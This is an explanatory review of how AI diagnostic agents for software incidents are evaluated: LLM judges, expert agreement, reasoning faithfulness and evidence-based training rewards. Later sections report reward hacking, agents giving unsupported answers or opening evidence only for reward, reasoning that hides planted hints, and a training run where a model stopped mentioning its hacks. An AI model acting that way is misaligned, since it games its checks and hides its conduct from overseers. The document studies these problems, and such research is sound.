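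Qwen3-4B usually gave a bad reason for its choice. In 76% of transcripts, it cited the size of an anomaly, but the component with the largest anomaly was the true cause in only 8% of the bank incidents. FoundRoot, a larger model trained to follow a diagnostic procedure, similarly chose the component with the most abnormal measurements as its top answer in 72% of cases. It was right 83% of the time when that component was the cause and never right otherwise. Its answers resemble those of SimpleRCA, the alert-counting program, even though they come with pages of reasoning.

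### What happened when researchers removed an error

The only way to find out whether an error causes wrong answers is to remove it and see what changes. Kim and colleagues tried this with Claude Sonnet 4 on 70 bank incidents. One prompt made the agent state a hypothesis for every category of measurement, so that it wouldn't skip any. The agent looked at more categories, but its accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, because it misinterpreted the additional data about as often as before. Another prompt described the common pitfalls, and the agent acknowledged them in its reasoning but still made the same mistakes.

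Changing how the controller and executor communicate worked better. In the original agent, they exchange only plain-language summaries. When the executor also returned its code and full output, and received more of the controller's reasoning, communication errors fell by about 14 percentage points for GPT-5 mini and 15 for Claude Sonnet 4. Runs also took 22.3% less time.

The effect on diagnosis is much less certain. On 41 bank incidents, GPT-5 mini went from zero correct answers to two, Gemini 2.5 Pro from one to three, and Solar Pro 2 from two to three. Changes this small could easily be due to chance. The starting scores are also oddly low, given that GPT-5 mini solved 11.8% of all the bank incidents and Gemini 19.9%. If the 41 included many incidents that the agents had already failed, trying again would probably have raised the scores on its own.

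An experiment by Lee and colleagues shows another way to misread an improvement. They gave Qwen3-4B a worked example in which a stronger model correctly diagnosed a different incident.

| Worked example | First answer correct |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Same root-cause component, names visible | 56% |
| Same root-cause component, names hidden | 21% |
| Different root-cause component, names visible | 9% |

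The jump to 56% came mostly from the model learning from the example which server to blame, rather than how to reason. Most of the gain disappeared when the researchers hid the component names. When the example had a different root cause, 44% of the answers copied that cause's name.

In the same study, correcting the model's input helped more than showing it good reasoning. Tomcat01's memory use rises and falls every few minutes as the software clears unused data. The usual alert rule compared it with only the preceding five minutes and flagged it as abnormal in 97% of periods without any fault. The researchers recalculated what was normal from the whole fault-free period, told the model how often each signal triggered a false alarm, and listed the components with the rarest signals first. The true cause then came first in two-thirds of the bank incidents, and accuracy rose before any training.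 Much of the problem was a misleading alert, but someone reading the original transcripts might have concluded that the model needed to reason better about memory.

None of these experiments isolates a single reasoning error. A better experiment would cut a transcript just before the error, have the model continue from there many times, and correct the error in half of the continuations. If the corrected half named the true cause more often, the error was making the diagnosis worse. Lee and colleagues already do part of this to collect training examples. They cut transcripts at up to three points and generate 16 continuations from each. Continuations from some of these points reach both right and wrong answers, and those points would be good places to start the experiment.

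## Language models as judges of diagnostic explanations

GPT-5 labelled the errors in the Waterloo transcripts, and o4-mini matched clinicians' reasons with those of the model under test. Both were LLM judges, language models that grade another model's answer or reasoning. Deciding whether a whole diagnosis explains a failure is harder than the fairly narrow task of matching one short reason to another, and even engineers who know the fix can disagree about it.

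### Twelve failures of driverless trucks

*From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that diagnoses software failures in driverless mining trucks at Volvo Autonomous Solutions. Each investigation starts from a short ticket and a recording of the truck's run. Several AI analysts study the same evidence with different methods, and the system merges and ranks their hypotheses. It also writes an event chain, which is a timeline of the important log messages, state changes and unusual signals around the failure.

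The researchers tested the system on 12 past incidents, chosen for variety, and restored the code to its state just before each fix. They evaluated the top three hypotheses for each incident in three ways. First, they compared the code locations in each hypothesis with the code that the real fix changed. Second, two engineers from the driving-software team, who could see the fix, independently rated each hypothesis from 1 to 5. A 4 means the right defect with an incomplete or partly wrong mechanism, and a 3 means the right subsystem or a contributing factor, but not the defect. Third, two LLM judges, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated the same hypotheses using the same instructions.

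An incident counts as solved for a rater who gave at least one of the three hypotheses a 4 or 5.

| Measure | Incidents solved, of 12 |
|---|---|
| Code location, right file | 10 |
| First expert | 9 |
| Second expert | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5 |

With only one expert, the study would have reported a success rate of either 75% or 33%, depending on which expert it used, and readers could not have inferred the other figure from the results.

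Some of this gap comes from the one-point difference between a 3 and a 4. In one incident, a safety check stopped a truck from emptying its load because the trailer was tilted. After a remote restart, the truck finished dumping at the same tilt. The system's top hypothesis was that the restart had created a new tilt check, which reports a safe angle until a timer runs out. The first expert gave this a 4 and the second gave it a 3, so the incident counted as solved only for the first expert. If a 3 had been enough, both experts would have accepted a hypothesis in 8 incidents instead of 4.

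Matching on code location gave a different result from the experts in 4 of the 12 incidents, counting a hypothesis as accepted if either expert accepted it. In three of them, the system named a file or module that the fix changed, but both experts rejected its explanation. In the fourth, no location matched, yet both experts gave the top hypothesis a 4. That incident is poorly suited to location matching because its fix covers 17 files. Compared with the stricter expert alone, the results differed in 9 of 12 incidents. Location matching takes little effort and measures whether an engineer would look in the right place, but it is a poor test of whether the explanation is right.

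The event chains did better than the hypotheses. Each expert and each LLM judge rated the chain for every incident, and none of the 48 ratings was the lowest possible, which was for a chain that "would have sent me the wrong way". In two incidents, both experts rejected every hypothesis but thought the event chain narrowed the search to the right area. This is a good reason to save the event chain even when the diagnosis fails.

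However, the evidence is weaker than the 48 ratings suggest. Half of them came from the LLM judges, which rated every chain as narrowing the search or better, while each expert rated three chains lower than that. The experts also knew the fix, so they could pick out the relevant events more easily than an engineer on call. The LLM judges were not useful for rating clutter, the number of irrelevant events in a chain. Their agreement with the experts ranged from −0.51 to 0.02 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level, compared with 0.44 between the experts.

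### Agreement with which expert?

Claude Sonnet 5 and the first expert agreed on whether each of the 12 incidents was solved, but they gave the same score to only 28% of the hypotheses. This is possible because scores of 4 and 5 both count as solved, while scores of 1 and 3 both count as unsolved. Such a judge might be good enough to estimate how many incidents a system solves, but not to choose between two hypotheses.

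The formula for Cohen's kappa shows how it allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The two experts' decisions make a small example:

| | Second expert accepts | Second expert rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert accepts | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| First expert rejects | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 4 | 8 | 12 |

They agreed on 7 of 12 incidents. If they had accepted incidents at random at the same rates, both would have accepted 9/12 × 4/12 = 25% of them and both would have rejected 3/12 × 8/12 = 17%. They would therefore have agreed by chance on 42%, or 5 of 12, so Cohen's kappa is (7 − 5) ÷ (12 − 5) = 0.29. A judge that accepted everything would agree with the first expert on 9 of 12 incidents, but its kappa would be 0.

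The low kappa of 0.29 reflects a difference in strictness rather than confusion. The first expert accepted 9 incidents, and the second accepted 4, all of which the first had also accepted. With those totals, their verdicts could match on at most 7 incidents, and they matched on all 7.

The same calculation for the LLM judges gives very different results depending on the expert:

| Judge | Agreement with first expert | Agreement with second expert |
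|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12 of 12 (κ = 1.00) | 7 of 12 (κ = 0.29) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8 of 12 (κ = 0.38) | 9 of 12 (κ = 0.47) |

Averaging a judge's agreement with the two experts doesn't show which judge is better. The experts disagreed on five of the 12 incidents, so any verdict on those five matches one expert and contradicts the other. A judge can therefore match at most 7 × 2 + 5 = 19 of the 24 expert decisions, or 79%. Claude Sonnet 5 reached that maximum, but so would a judge that agreed with the experts on the seven undisputed incidents and guessed at random on the rest. Combining the experts' verdicts into one standard doesn't help either, because requiring both to accept reproduces the second expert's verdicts and requiring only one reproduces the first's.

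A claim that a judge is "90% accurate" therefore means little without figures for the experts' agreement with each other and the judge's agreement with each expert. The claim should also state how accepted diagnoses will be used, because one that identifies the right defect but gets the mechanism partly wrong may be fine if an engineer will review the fix, but may not be if a program will apply a repair automatically.

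The perfect match with the first expert is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a judge that agreed with this expert only 78% of the time would still match on all 12 incidents about once in 20 tries. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, had written the hypotheses it graded, and models can favour their own output. Riddell and colleagues avoided this by choosing a judge that wasn't one of the models they tested.

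### A wrong diagnosis that scores 0.60

Some scores mix correctness with presentation, which causes trouble even if every expert agrees on the cause. Bi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *JustDiag!*, describe a diagnostic agent that records its evidence, competing hypotheses and unresolved contradictions. They tested it on 66 real data-centre incidents with GPT-5.4 as the judge. An outcome judge compares the diagnosis with an engineer's written account of the incident and combines four scores:

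Outcome = 0.40 × correctness + 0.25 × evidence + 0.25 × coherence + 0.10 × actionability

An agent that blames the wrong service but cites real readings, gives a coherent explanation and recommends specific repairs could score 0 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.60. An agent that names the right cause and nothing else would get 0.40. The wrong diagnosis would also score above JustDiag's own average of 57.7 out of 100.

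It is unclear whether GPT-5.4 would score it this way. A judge that can see the engineer's account might mark a wrong diagnosis down on all four scores. In *Brittlebench* (2026), a judge scored several aspects of models' reasoning separately, but the scores all had correlations of at least 0.9, so they were close to a single overall impression. If the same is true here, the weights hardly matter, but good presentation could raise the correctness score itself. Publishing the four averages separately would help. Multiplying by correctness instead of adding it would ensure that a completely wrong diagnosis scores zero.

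The process judge reads the agent's record and averages five scores, for evidence, alternatives, contradictions, traceability and uncertainty. It sensibly leaves out correctness. But the outcome judge is also given the alternatives and conflicts in the record, and its instructions allow partial credit for them, so the outcome score depends partly on the process.

Two published incidents show that a tidy record can be a poor guide to whether a diagnosis is correct. In one, the engineer's account blames a burst of network traffic that exhausted a server, but JustDiag blamed disk writes and marked the incident as resolved, with no unresolved conflicts. In the other, JustDiag's leading hypothesis, a flood of connections, matched the engineer's account, but it marked the incident as stalled because one check was missing. An engineer reading only the status would trust the diagnosis that disagreed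 with the engineer's account. Bi and colleagues call these accounts "silver" references because the engineers may be wrong too, so the disk-write diagnosis may not be a mistake.

JustDiag scored 57.7 on outcome and 50.5 on process, compared with 51.0 and 44.0 for a version without the explicit record-keeping. Two outside systems scored below 10 on process, but they don't export this kind of record, so their scores mostly reflect missing fields. Bi and colleagues report no human check of the judge, so it is unclear how much of the improvement an engineer would notice.

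### The unscored chains in ITBench

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora et al., 2026) uses a simpler rubric for incidents from ITBench, IBM's benchmark of IT tasks. In a single call, the judge matches the agent's root causes against the reference, calculates precision, recall and F1, and scores the stated reason for each correct cause. An equivalent reason gets 1, one missing a key detail gets 0.5, and a wrong one gets 0. For example, "configmap updated" would get 0.5 if the reference specifies which setting changed.

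The judge scores reasons only for the causes that the agent got right. An agent that finds one of three causes and explains it perfectly would therefore get 1.0 for reasoning, although its recall is 0.33. When Jha and colleagues tested their own agent with six models, its reasoning score was only 3 to 9 points below its root-cause recall. Either the agent nearly always understood the causes it found or the judge was generous, and only a comparison with human graders could show which.

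This rubric doesn't score the causal chain, although the data needed to do so is available. In one incident, a changed setting makes a traffic generator send far too many requests to a web shop. The reference chain runs from the setting through three parts of the generator to the shop's entry point. Agents must also submit a chain, with a condition and an effect for each link, but they could reverse every link and still get full marks.

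ITBench's evaluation toolkit includes an optional score for the propagation chain, but the example command for these incidents scores only the root causes and the reasons. Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA* (2026), a version for comparing the leading models, scores only the root causes. An agent gets zero if it misses any root cause. Otherwise, its score is the share of the causes it named that are correct.

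Much of this work doesn't need a judge. The reference already has a text pattern for each component and a list of equivalent names, and the agents must write names in a fixed format. A program could match the names and calculate both the root-cause F1 and an edge F1 for the chain. The judge would then have to assess only the reasons.

### What sways a judge

Experiments on other tasks suggest that reading an agent's explanation could lead a judge to accept more wrong answers or reject more right ones. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, gave ten judges the same answers with and without the reasoning behind them. On one set of 500 factual questions, 23.2% of the answers were right. Qwen3-8B accepted 57.8% of all the answers when it saw them alone and 88.0% when it also saw the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted fewer answers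 with the reasoning, 18.8% compared with 43.0%, but it wrongly rejected 10.2% of all the answers, up from 2.2%.

They also tested fluency by adding four true but irrelevant sentences, such as one about the Earth's orbit, to the start of the reasoning. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, although 44.8% of the answers in that set were right. Putting the same sentences at the end lowered the rate only to 39.2%. An agent that opens its report with a few harmless log lines might therefore lose points for a correct diagnosis.

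Newer models are better at judging explanations, but a plausible one can still mislead them. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) found that 14 judges rejected wrong answers about 13 percentage points less often when the answers came with a plausible explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna were exceptions and rejected them more often. It was mainly the argument that persuaded the judges. After seeing a plausible explanation, they accepted 36% to 39% of the answers they had called "definitely incorrect", compared with only 10% after seeing a text in the same format that gave no support for the answer.

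Preference for length is harder to measure because longer answers are often better. *MM-OPERA* (2025) reports a correlation between length and score of 0.376 for ordinary judging and 0.291 for step-by-step judging, but neither figure separates padding from substance. *BabelJudge* (2026) isolates the effect of padding by adding redundant repeated steps to a correct trajectory and measuring how often the judge prefers the longer version. The same test would be easy to run on diagnostic agents' trajectories by repeating some of their queries.

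Judges also tend to overlook missing steps. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) examined 17 disagreements between its automatic checker of mathematical solutions and GPT-5.4. The checker was wrong in 13, and in 10 of those it had accepted a solution that omitted an important step. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that the prompt greatly affects how many omissions judges catch. They caught 31% with a generic prompt and 79% with a list of error types, both with a 20% false alarm rate. With a prompt aimed at omissions, they caught 90% but also flagged half of the sound reasoning.

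Omissions matter for causal chains because an agent can name the right root cause and give a believable chain, such as database → checkout → frontend, that leaves out inventory. But these experiments don't establish that a right final answer makes judges lenient. To test that, researchers could pair the same flawed chain with a right root cause and with a wrong one, then compare the scores for the chain.

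Finally, the same judge can give different verdicts on the same item. Setting a model's temperature to zero removes the deliberate randomness in its output, but hosted models still vary. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), verdicts at temperature zero varied between runs for 0.13% of items with a Claude Haiku model and 5% to 10% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Among close calls, about 40% varied. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two older models and found that zero temperature reduced the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

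### Remedies and their limits

Giving the judge a reference chain to check against works well if there is only one right answer. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a reference raised a judge's balanced accuracy on factual questions from 0.645 to 0.919, where 0.5 is guessing. On article summaries, where many versions are acceptable, a judge scored 0.552 with a reference summary and 0.565 with neither the reference nor the article. A root cause usually has one right answer, but the chain can often be described in several acceptable ways, so a reference may help less in scoring it.

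Gaps in the reference also affect the judge's scores. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) describes 26 answers that the reference labels marked wrong but human annotators found correct. Judges with only the references gave these answers average scores of about 0.3, while judges with retrieved facts gave 0.65 to 0.78. For diagnosis, this suggests giving the judge the telemetry as well as the chain. Even then, judges may ignore a reference that conflicts with what they learned in training. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found this by replacing reference answers with wrong ones. A judge that has learned about typical web shops might likewise ignore a reference that describes an unusual fault.

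In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), warning the judges that the reference might be incomplete helped three of the four catch most of the faults that a damaged record had made them miss, but it also brought back their false alarms.

Structured output reduces the influence of fluent prose by putting the cause, the links and the evidence in separate fields. An agent can still invent what it enters in those fields, and systems that don't use the format look worse than they are, as in the JustDiag comparison. Deterministic matching can then check names, links and numbers, but it can't determine whether two differently worded mechanisms are the same, and it fails on cases like the fix that spans 17 files.

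A second judge from another company is useful mainly for exposing disagreement. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, 12 of 15 expected rankings held in every rerun of the main judge, but only 8 held across all judges. In the truck study, the two LLM judges accepted 9 and 5 incidents, nearly reproducing the experts' disagreement. Voting doesn't necessarily resolve such disagreements. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026), which tested judges on valid but unusual solutions to equations, found that majority voting over a judge's repeated attempts can amplify systematic mistakes. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that, for essays, rerunning a biased judge measures its bias more precisely.

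A judge can still be misled when it investigates for itself. In one test from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly, but marked the run as a failure because of a false note from a supposed expert.

The remaining option is to check a sample of the judge's verdicts by hand. Planted errors can supplement this with little extra work. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tests judges on trajectories whose labels are correct by construction, so any flag on a trajectory without an error is a false alarm. But only engineers can say whether an explanation would have helped them, and at least two should rate each diagnosis. The sample also has to be fairly large, because if a judge matches an expert on 54 of 60 diagnoses, its true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 80% to 95%.

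The result then applies only to that judge with that prompt. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 combinations of model, prompt and rating scale, and their accuracy ranged only from 92.7% to 98.3%. But a longer, more detailed prompt reduced the rate of lenient verdicts from 81.3% to 52.4%. On items where the judges almost agreed, that rate was 0% for GPT-5.5 and 100% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. A team that changes its judge's model or prompt therefore needs to repeat the human check before comparing new scores with old ones.

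## Whether the chain shown produced the answer, and what training on it does

A judge with a good reference can tell whether an agent's causal chain is true, but not whether the chain led the agent to its answer. Suppose an agent diagnosing the web shop sees the word "database" in an alert and immediately blames the database. It then writes database → inventory → checkout → frontend because web shops often fail that way. Every link is correct, but the agent would have given the same answer without them. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer, so this agent's reasoning is unfaithful.

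An engineer repairing this outage may not mind, since the chain is true and the telemetry can confirm it. But if the next alert mentions the database and the fault is elsewhere, the same agent will probably blame the database again and write an equally convincing chain. Faithfulness therefore matters most for predicting when an agent will be wrong. It doesn't guarantee a correct diagnosis, because an agent can faithfully report a chain that it got by misreading a log.

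### Planting a hint

One way to test faithfulness is to add a hint to the prompt and see whether the model mentions it. For a diagnostic agent, the hint could be a note in the ticket that last week's outage came from payments. The researchers run each incident with and without the note. If the agent blames payments only when the note is there, the note probably influenced the answer, and faithful reasoning would mention it:

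Disclosure rate = switches to the hinted answer that mention the hint ÷ all switches to the hinted answer

Answers can also change between identical runs, so the experiment needs repeated runs without the note. If 40 of 100 answers switch to payments with the note and 10 switch when the run is repeated without it, the note explains only about 30 of the 40 switches, and explanations for the other 10 aren't unfaithful if they omit it.

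Turpin, Michael and colleagues ran experiments of this kind in 2023, in *Language models don't always say what they think*. In one, every worked example in the prompt had (A) as the correct option. Models then favoured (A) on new questions and gave explanations that didn't mention the pattern. *DataTrace* cites this work as a reason to score evidence separately from the answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that newer models that write out long reasoning before they answer also often used a hint without mentioning it.

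The same design would suit diagnosis. The worked examples that Lee and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B were close to planted hints, since the model often copied the cause named in the example. Counting how many of the transcripts with a copied cause mention the example would give a disclosure rate. Even if that rate were high, a model that reports using a note in the ticket may not report relying on a similar incident from its training data.

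### Evidence opened and evidence used

Tool logs avoid part of this problem. The software around the agent writes the log, so a table appears in it only if the agent requested that table.

A log entry shows only that the agent opened the evidence. On ten incidents that *DataTrace* took from real reports by database users, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini each opened every object on the reference path in all 20 runs. GPT-5 still named the wrong object in 30% of runs, and GPT-5-mini in 55%. An agent can also open the right table but give the right answer for some other reason, and its log would look the same as that of a careful investigation.

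*DataTrace* tested whether answers depend on the evidence by hiding some of it. It ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 55 tasks, first normally and then with an intervention. When a tool call first exposed an object on the reference path, the intervention replaced the result with a notice that access was restricted. The agent could continue investigating, and the call still counted towards its evidence coverage. In the exchange-rate example, the agent would ask for the payments table and get the notice instead of rows.

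The agent gave 17 correct answers with enough evidence in the normal runs, and 2 of these (12%) changed when the researchers hid evidence. None of its three unsupported correct answers changed.

This is the direction to expect if supported answers depend more on the evidence, but 20 runs are far too few to show that they do. With 2 changes in 17 runs, the true rate could be from about 1% to 36%, and with none in 3 runs, it could be as high as 71%. If the two changes fell at random among the 20 runs, both would land in the larger group 72% of the time.

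The experiment also had no second normal run for comparison. The model's output is partly random, so the two answers might have changed even without masking.

Even a precise estimate of 12% would be hard to interpret, because it could mean either that the agent mostly ignores what it opens or that it found the same fact elsewhere. If the exchange-rate table is hidden, an agent could still find the date error in the code that builds it. Something similar happened in column-rename tasks when the researchers withheld the faulty object's code. The new column name was still visible in the table's schema and sample rows. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62.5%, and every remaining correct answer was unsupported. These percentages are multiples of one eighth, so there may have been as few as eight runs.

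Changing the evidence would be a better test than hiding it. Researchers could show the agent correctly dated exchange rates and put a convincing fault in the payments table. An agent that uses what it reads should blame payments, while one that decided from the symptom alone would still blame the exchange rates. *DataTrace* proposes a version of this test that uses decoys as a next step.

### Imitation and practice

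The difference between opening evidence and using it matters more in training, because a model can learn to exploit it. Keeping only successful runs as training examples doesn't solve this. In a *DataTrace* pilot, three GPT models inspected less than half of the reference path in 27% to 33% of the runs that had a correct diagnosis and a working repair. Training on all the successful runs would teach an agent to take shortcuts.

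The researchers therefore built demonstrations that follow the reference path and rule out the decoys. They trained Qwen3-30B, a model with downloadable weights, to imitate these demonstrations, and compared this with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks itself and training makes its higher-scoring attempts more likely. The table shows results on the same batch of about 500 new attempts. The second row shows a variant of imitation that gives more weight to higher-reward examples.

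| Training | Accuracy | Correct but unsupported, of all attempts | Unsupported share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.2% | 4.8% | 16.3% |
| Reward-weighted imitation | 22.7% | 10.5% | 46.5% |
| Imitation | 17.1% | 20.0% | 52.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 36.7% | 2.0% | 5.4% |

The imitation row contains an error, because unsupported correct answers can't outnumber correct answers. The 52.1% also appears elsewhere in the paper, so it is probably right. If the 20.0% is also right, accuracy was about 38%, and imitation raised accuracy instead of lowering it.

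A second imitation experiment makes that more plausible. Training raised accuracy from 22.8% to 34.1%, but it also raised the share of correct answers that were unsupported, meaning they lacked enough evidence, from 9.8% to 39.3%. Correct answers with enough evidence barely changed, from 20.6% to 20.7% of attempts, so nearly all of the gain in accuracy came from unsupported answers. With a different selection of training tasks, about 70% of the gain came from unsupported answers.

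The researchers suggest that examples of careful investigation had this effect because the short demonstrations taught the model to answer decisively and avoid decoys, but not to work out the evidence for a new fault. They then trained the model on pairs of runs with the same correct answer, to prefer the run that followed the evidence over the one that skipped it. This didn't lower the unsupported share either. The supported run in each pair was also longer and used more tools, so the model may have learned those superficial differences.

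### How the evidence reward works

In the reinforcement learning experiment, the model attempted each task 12 times. Leaving out a penalty for blaming a decoy, each attempt scored:

Reward = 0 if the answer is wrong, or a + b × evidence recall if it is right

The constants a and b set how much correctness and evidence count. Training makes attempts that score above their group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely.

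Suppose a and b are both 1, and the model makes three attempts at the exchange-rate task. One is correct with full recall and scores 2. Another is correct after opening only one of the three objects on the path and scores 1.33. The third is wrong and scores 0. The unsupported answer scores above the average of 1.11, so training still reinforces it, though less than the supported one. Without the wrong attempt, the average would be 1.67, and training would discourage the unsupported answer. The reward therefore discourages shortcuts mainly on tasks that the model usually gets right.

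It also needs some supported answers to reinforce. Qwen2.5-14B could diagnose column renames but almost never inspected enough evidence, so its groups had no better example to learn from. Two rounds of training lowered its unsupported share only from 27.6% to 26.3%. By contrast, all 60 of Qwen3-30B's correct answers on missing values and duplicate keys were supported, so training had no shortcuts to discourage.

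### How much the reward explains

The fall from 16.3% to 5.4% is unlikely to be chance, since the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 4 to 18 percentage points. But much of it may not come from rewarding evidence. In a separate test on column renames, the researchers removed the evidence term and rewarded only correct answers:

| Reward used in training | Unsupported share of correct answers |
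|---|---|
| No training | 62.2% |
| Correct answers only | 29.2% |
| Correct answers and evidence | 20.8% |

Rewarding only correct answers achieved about 80% of the reduction, plausibly because attempts that inspect the evidence reach the right answer more often, so rewarding the answer also reinforces the inspection. The difference between imitation and reinforcement learning may therefore come more from learning from the agent's own attempts than from the evidence reward.

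The improvement also depends on the task. On column renames in two other pipelines, the unsupported share fell from 71.9% to 37.5% and from 76.5% to 60.8%, so most correct answers in the second pipeline still lacked evidence after training.

In a related training scheme, a generator repeatedly selects new tasks on which the agent takes shortcuts. This scheme produced no clear gain on the frozen board, the 64 tasks used to compare models. Qwen3-30B answered correctly in 5 of 128 attempts both before and after training, and the number of those answers with enough evidence rose from two to four. The stronger Qwen3.6-27B went from 75 correct answers to 77, with ten lacking enough evidence each time.

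Longer training didn't reliably improve results. Over six rounds of the same scheme, Qwen3-30B's unsupported share fell from 50.7% to 18.5% in the second round, rose to 48.2% in the third and ended at 32.8%. Stopping after the second round would have made the training look much more successful.

### Training on what a model writes

Google has published a less encouraging result about training and written reasoning. It concerns reward hacks, which are ways to get a high score without doing the task properly. For example, a coding model might write a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected outputs.

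The result is in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. To estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning, Google analysed an existing small run that wasn't part of any production model. Over the course of training:

- Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the written reasoning.
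- Features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common.
- The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% reflects the number of hacks, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end, with silent hacks rising from about 11 to 46 and openly discussed ones falling only from about 89 to 80. The 61% therefore seems to describe the model's vocabulary, not the number of hacks it discussed. With a silent share of 36.4%, a 61% fall in openly discussed hacks would mean that the total had dropped by almost half. The model probably still mentioned most of its hacks, but in fewer or milder words.

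In a comparable run where the model's reasoning was not visible, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that pressure on the reasoning changed the wording, but weaker evidence that it caused the extra hacks, because the quoted comparison covers only what the model wrote.

For a diagnostic agent, a penalty for writing "I haven't checked inventory, so this is a guess" could create similar pressure. That sentence is useful to an engineer. The agent could avoid the penalty by checking inventory, but leaving out the sentence is easier, and a metric based only on the written reasoning would still improve.

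Models may differ in how easily they can do this. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro controlled its written reasoning better than any other current model on the CoTControl benchmark, and that Gemini models are generally better at this than OpenAI's. Monitoring depends on this reasoning as well as on an agent's actions. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in its tests of unreleased models, several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

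### Why the two results differ

*DataTrace* rewarded actions in the tool log, while the training pressure in Google's run applied to what the model wrote. A model can stop mentioning a shortcut and still take it, but it can't add a table to the log without at least requesting it. That is a likely reason training changed the investigation in *DataTrace* and the description in Google's run.

Whether the signal is a reward or a penalty probably matters less than whether it depends on what the agent writes or on a record of what it did. Rewarding an agent for writing "I verified this in the logs" would encourage false claims of verification, and penalising it for admitting a guess would encourage it to stop admitting guesses. A penalty for a recorded action, such as repeating the same query, would be harder to avoid without changing behaviour.

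Rewarding a stated chain for its edge F1 would fall in between. The agent would have to get the links right, and correct links are useful to an engineer whether or not the chain produced the answer. But the agent could learn which chains are common in the training system instead of investigating each incident, so the test incidents should come from a system with different connections.

The two studies also used different models, tasks and training methods, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of scoring actions instead of words. An experiment could isolate it by training the same agent on the same incidents separately with each of three rewards, for the answer alone, for the recorded evidence and for the written reasoning. *DataTrace* already has the first two.

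### Opening evidence without using it

An agent can still game a reward for recorded actions. It could read an error message, decide on the answer, and then open enough objects on the likely path for the answer to count as supported. If objects named in the lineage count as inspected, a single lineage query might cover much of the path. The reward in the reinforcement learning experiment also had no term for precision or resource use, so opening extra tables carried no penalty except that it used up the limited steps.

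In that experiment, an agent got credit for evidence only if its answer was right. The scheme with the task generator, like the keyword matching in AIOps2025, gave credit for evidence even when the answer was wrong, so an agent could get part of the reward for opening the right tables without learning anything from them.

The published results don't show whether *DataTrace*'s agents learned such habits. The unsupported share is calculated from evidence recall, which training rewarded, so the share would fall even if the agents ignored everything they opened. Accuracy rose by 7.5 percentage points, which suggests that the agents weren't opening tables only to earn reward. But training also rewarded correct answers, and that alone could have raised accuracy.

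Running the evidence-swapping test before and after training would help settle this. If training taught the agent to use evidence, its answers should follow the altered evidence more often after training. If they don't, even though the agent opens more of the path, it has probably learned to open evidence for the reward. The comparison is valid only if the swapping test is not part of the training reward.
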